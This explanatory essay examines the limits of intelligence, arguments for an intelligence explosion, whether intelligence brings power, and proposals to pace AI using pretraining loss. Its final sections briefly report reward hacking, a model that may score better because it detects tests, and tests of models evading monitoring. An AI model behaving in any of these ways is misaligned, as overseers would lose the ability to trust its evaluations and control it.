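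The EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* explains that the technique could in theory raise an inherited trait by several standard deviations, but that the main difficulty is making the sperm and eggs. The polygenic scores would also become less accurate with each round, as the embryos became less like the people whose data were used to set the weights.

### Which limits apply to which minds?

Some limits on human intelligence would apply to any thinking machine, while others come from being made of neurons or being born a primate.

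| What has the limit | Limits |
|---|---|
| Any physical computer | the speed of light, waste heat, problems that grow exponentially harder |
| Evolved brains | slow nerve signals, bulky wiring, proteins in water as the building material, harmful mutations |
| Primate bodies | scarce food, a narrow birth canal, a long and dangerous childhood |

The limits of primate bodies are the easiest to overcome, and people have already overcome some of them through farming and medicine. Computers also avoid the limits of brains. A nerve signal takes 15 milliseconds to cross a brain. Light in an optical fibre travels about 3,000 kilometres in that time, so parts of a computer on opposite sides of a continent can exchange signals about as quickly as opposite ends of a brain.

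Physics limits computers, but it would allow far more computation than the brain does on the same power. Any machine that erases information must give off at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat per bit at body temperature, so on the brain's 20 watts it could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. The brain's 10^11 neurons send fewer than 10^14 signals a second, even if they all fire as fast as they can. Each signal may reach thousands of other neurons, but even if each arrival counts as a separate operation, the total is far below the physical limit.

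More computation does not always bring much more ability. If each item added to a problem doubles the work, a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. Bengio had this kind of wall in mind, and a faster machine would need a better method to get past it. But where the wall is depends on the problem and the method, and there is no reason it should be just above human ability in every field.

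## What follows for superintelligence?

The claim that humans are only just clever enough for civilisation is often the first step in an argument that ends with machines far more intelligent and powerful than people. Each step in that argument needs its own premise.

| Step | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| Humans are near the civilisation threshold | People began building a civilisation soon after they became clever enough |
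| Higher levels of intelligence are possible | The ceiling is not just above the human level |
| Machines can reach those levels | Engineers can find a design that runs on hardware they can build |
| Machines will reach them quickly | Better machines speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down |
| Those machines will have great power | Intelligence limits power more than resources or access do |

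The first step limits how far humans can be above the threshold, but not how far they can be below a ceiling. If the threshold is at 100 on an imaginary scale and humans are at 102, the ceiling could be at 103 or 10,000.

Evidence that humans are near the threshold for building a civilisation does not favour a higher ceiling on intelligence. Suppose the threshold is 100. If the ceiling is 103, every species that builds a civilisation must be within three points of the threshold, whereas a ceiling of 10,000 would also allow species far above it. Finding humans at 102 is therefore at least as likely under the lower ceiling. Evidence that humans are far above the threshold would better support the possibility of superintelligence, because the ceiling would have to be at least as high as humans are.

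The evidence that intelligence could exceed the human level includes inherited variation among people, the physical limits of computers and recent proofs by AI systems, and none of it depends on when farming began.

Showing that a better mind is possible also does not show how to build one. AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but no computer could run it. Engineers have built machines that surpass the best people at proving some theorems, but they have not yet shown that they can do the same for judging which research is worth doing.

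### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms a mind far above ours could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation in many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

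Speed is the easiest of these to define. A copy of a scientist that ran 10,000 times as fast could do four years of thinking in about three and a half hours. It would beat the original at any task that depends on thinking time. We can tell this without deciding whether scientists are cleverer than novelists. Time also has a true zero, so "10,000 times as fast" has an exact meaning, unlike "10,000 times as intelligent".

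We can judge a collective superintelligence by what it gets done. A million workers will outperform ten at any job they can divide, such as searching a library or testing a million chemicals. They may do no better at a problem that requires one person to have a good idea. Whether a group is superintelligent therefore depends on which tasks we list, but we can compare two groups on those tasks without ranking all minds.

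Quality superintelligence is the form that best fits Yudkowsky's line, but it does not need the line either. We could call one mind better in quality than another if it can solve every problem the other can, and also some that the other could not solve in any amount of time. This gives only a partial order. To judge whether a mind is "vastly" better, we could ask how many people would have to work for how long to match its results. Its advantage is equivalent to speed or numbers if a thousand people could do it in a year, and is one of quality in the strictest sense if no team could ever do it.

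### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that minds of this last kind can exist. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. He compares them to universal computers, each of which can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations is similarly all-or-nothing, and that people have it. If so, other minds could surpass people only in speed and memory, both of which people can increase with paper and computers.

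If Deutsch is right, a superintelligence could not be to people what people are to chimpanzees. In his view, people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood, and chimpanzees are not. That leaves no further step of the same kind above people. This is a good reply to anyone who expects another such gap only because there has already been one.

However, the mathematics of universal computers is about running a program that someone has already written. A patient person with a pencil can follow any program but might never have thought of it. Deutsch's claim is about finding explanations, and nobody has proved that people could find all of them, even with unlimited time.

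Large differences in speed also matter more than Deutsch's argument suggests. A person doing one simple operation a second by hand would need about 32 million years to match one second of work by a computer that performs 10^15 operations a second. People could use a computer too, as Deutsch might reply, but they would still have to understand its results. If a machine wrote 100 million words of reasoning a day, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than two years to read one day's output. They would never catch up, even if they could in principle understand everything the machine did.

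The AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication fits this description. Mathematicians can study the proof, as Deutsch would expect, but they had not found it in decades of their own work. In a competition with a deadline, needing another century to find the winning idea is little different in practice from never being able to find it.

### Can machines keep improving themselves?

The usual reason to expect rapid progress comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

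The philosopher David Chalmers identified the premise that this argument needs, which *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in a machine's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in its ability to design its successor. If every generation is 10 per cent better than the last, then after 25 such improvements the machine is more than ten times as good as the original. But improvements can also continue forever without reaching a fixed level. In an example from Toby Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), each improvement is half as large as the one before. A machine that starts at 1 and first gains 0.5 reaches 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875 and so on, but never 2.

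In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) questions the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that Chalmers, Bostrom and others have not justified their assumptions about growth. One of his reasons is that research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but sustaining that pace eventually took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress could also stall on whichever part of the work is hardest to speed up, such as building factories or running experiments.

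Thorstad also disputes Bostrom's estimate of how hard it is to improve a machine's intelligence. Bostrom treats the rate at which that intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If steady effort doubles intelligence every 18 months, recalcitrance must halve with each doubling. Once the machine provides the effort itself, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. According to the EA Forum's *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad replies that hardware has improved far faster than intelligence over the past fifty years, so recalcitrance has probably been rising.

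Both sides assume it makes sense to say intelligence has doubled, but no test has established a unit that would give that claim meaning. The same improvement can look linear or exponential, depending on how it is measured. Suppose every doubling of a chess program's hardware adds 50 rating points. Its rating then rises in equal steps while the hardware grows exponentially, which looks like diminishing returns. But each 50 points also multiplies the program's odds against a fixed opponent by 1.33, so its playing strength, measured by odds, grows exponentially too. Thorstad's argument is stronger when he counts researchers, because that doesn't require deciding how to measure intelligence.

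Several recent models of self-improvement avoid the problem in a similar way. They assume that AI systems can already do research as well as people, and measure how much of this work a fixed number of computers can do. Ord gives the standard equation:

rate of improvement = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here A is the efficiency of the AI systems and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is at most 1 because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose λ is 0.75. If β is 0.5, every doubling of efficiency raises the percentage growth rate by about 19 per cent, so progress keeps accelerating. If β is 1, every doubling lowers that rate by about 16 per cent.

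Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find means β is above zero, but progress still accelerates as long as β is less than λ. The evidence on which is larger is weak. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes estimates for software research as compatible with accelerating growth but inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds a second condition for when AI can't yet do every research task. Research capacity then grows only as fast as effective computing power grows or the bottleneck at tasks only people can do eases, whichever is slower.

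Ord calls the result of the standard equation an "efficiency explosion", because it produces more artificial researchers rather than cleverer ones. In Bostrom's terms, it leads to collective superintelligence, and it does not require that intelligence can be ranked on one scale.

Ord also shows that the length of each round of improvement is crucial. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. But training and testing a new system always takes some time, so the rounds can't keep halving. If every round took two months and doubled efficiency, efficiency would grow 64-fold in a year. This is exponential growth, without the vertical curve that "singularity" suggests, but it would be more than fast enough for the fourth step of the argument.

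Some direct evidence now comes from METR's investigation of how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the company's research, which thezvi summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no diminishing returns strong enough to stop the acceleration from continuing. The estimate relies on Epoch's index, so "twice as fast" partly reflects how Epoch spaced its scale. A doubling is far short of the explosion that Thorstad doubts, but it is evidence against the idea that harder problems had already cancelled out the help from AI.

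Thorstad seems right that nobody has shown that self-improvement will quickly make machines orders of magnitude more intelligent. But superintelligence doesn't depend on rapid self-improvement, since ordinary research could also produce it, only more slowly.

### Does intelligence bring power?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that discussions of superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people had before farming, but people today can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this greater power to knowledge, tools and institutions, and suggest that modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with their distant ancestors.

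It follows that comparing an AI system with an unaided person is misleading, because people will have AI tools too. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect little room for improvement at some important tasks. They predict AI will do little better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. Elections depend partly on events that nobody can foresee, so even the best possible forecaster would often be wrong. For safety, they would focus on controlling what AI systems can do and access, rather than on how intelligent the systems are.

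The history of farming and cities supports their main premise. Groups became far more powerful by sharing knowledge, while their members' brains did not change comparably. If Anyone Builds It, which argues that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, also grants that greater intelligence may not always lead directly to greater power.

But AI systems can also use tools and institutions. They can write software, learn from libraries and work in large teams, and a company can copy one that does a job well. If power comes from organised groups with good tools, a large group of AI systems could become powerful without any member being much cleverer than a person.

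The comparison with people who use AI also depends on the people still contributing something. For some years after computers beat the world chess champion, teams of people and programs could beat programs playing alone. Now the programs are so strong that a human partner has little to add. If the same thing happened in engineering or military planning, a person with an AI system would be no more capable than the system alone, and probably slower.

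Narayanan and Kapoor's best point is that a machine can't spend money it doesn't have or enter a properly locked system, however intelligent it is. But access is hard to limit when companies or armies gain an advantage by giving their machines more freedom. Farming spread through the same kind of competition, even though the first farmers seem to have eaten worse than foragers.

History also suggests that a modest technological lead can be enough for one society to conquer another. The Spanish who conquered Mexico in the sixteenth century were no more intelligent than the Aztecs, but they had steel, horses and many local allies, and smallpox killed much of the population. This supports the view that power depends on more than intelligence, but it is less reassuring about machines, because a system that was better than humans only at research might invent tools that gave it or its owner such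 a lead.

### Superintelligence without a scale

We can define superintelligence by dominance, meaning that a machine does better than the best person at every intellectual activity. Good's definition covers all such activities, so we could list them and compare scores on each, without measuring anyone's overall intelligence or deciding how much chess is worth compared with poetry. The phrase "far surpass" in his definition can have a separate meaning for each task, such as a lead of 700 rating points in chess or a hundredth of the usual number of errors in diagnosing an illness.

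Researchers at Google DeepMind used this kind of comparison to define a set of levels for AI. According to Fortune (2024), the levels run from "emerging" to "superhuman", and a superhuman system performs a wide range of tasks better than all humans. A system could reach the top level by beating the best people by a small margin or an enormous one.

A machine that beat everyone at 99 of the 100 tasks on a list would not dominate people across the whole list, but how reassuring that is depends on the remaining task. If the machine fell short at loading a dishwasher, that would protect nobody, but if it fell short at making long-term plans, that might prevent most of the harm it could otherwise do.

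A system could therefore be dangerous long before it met any definition of superintelligence. One that was no better than a good programmer, but could break into computers and run as a million copies, might do great damage even if it was hopeless at poetry and philosophy. Armstrong's lopsided mind was likewise more powerful than a balanced one. Conversely, a machine could outperform people at every task on the list and cause little harm if it had no goals of its own and its users had good judgement and good intentions.

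### A speed limit based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes compared with people. Their statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes that companies pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. It recommends a measure called perplexity, used alongside other tests, as the most promising basis for the limits, and calls it "our closest approximation of model IQ".

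Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text.

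Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On a sample of the company's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the losses use natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a first limit that none will cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models.

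Perplexity is hard to use for comparing language models with people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages from the web. They were right 29 per cent of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, people also had worse perplexity than GPT-2-large, a model from 2019. Perplexity can rank language models, but it ranks people below much less capable models, built years before AI could do most office work.

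Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but he objects to using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks such as programming and get rewards for success. The table compares four OpenAI models, using figures from his article as reproduced by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index.

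| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan thinks loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities "but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A speed limit needs an upper bound. Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, so the disagreement is mostly about how much this matters.

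Distances on the loss scale are also hard to interpret. Some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so no model's loss can fall below a certain floor, and nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach it. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Epoch's index shows no acceleration of that size, according to 机器之心. Two reasonable measures therefore give different answers about how fast AI is becoming more intelligent.

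We also can't predict from a loss figure what a model will be able to do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the loss graph.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make their loss look worse than it is. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company would give up almost nothing, whereas making a model look bad on tests of useful work would usually mean selling a worse product. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that gives every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one.

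Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. As evidence, he cites four Claude models that went through this later training at about the same time. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the most capable, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. He admits that this evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, which may be the only reason it behaved better.

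Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on perplexity, because it would slow development and companies could improve the rules later. But they doubt it would be enough on its own, because they think further training might already be able to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. That AI could then help build more intelligent systems despite the limit.

Kaplan would share loss figures but rely on several measures, including an index of what finished models can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, with outside evaluators working inside companies to check the results. A model might be able to evade monitoring while still being worse than people at many other things, so these tests could give a warning that no overall score would.
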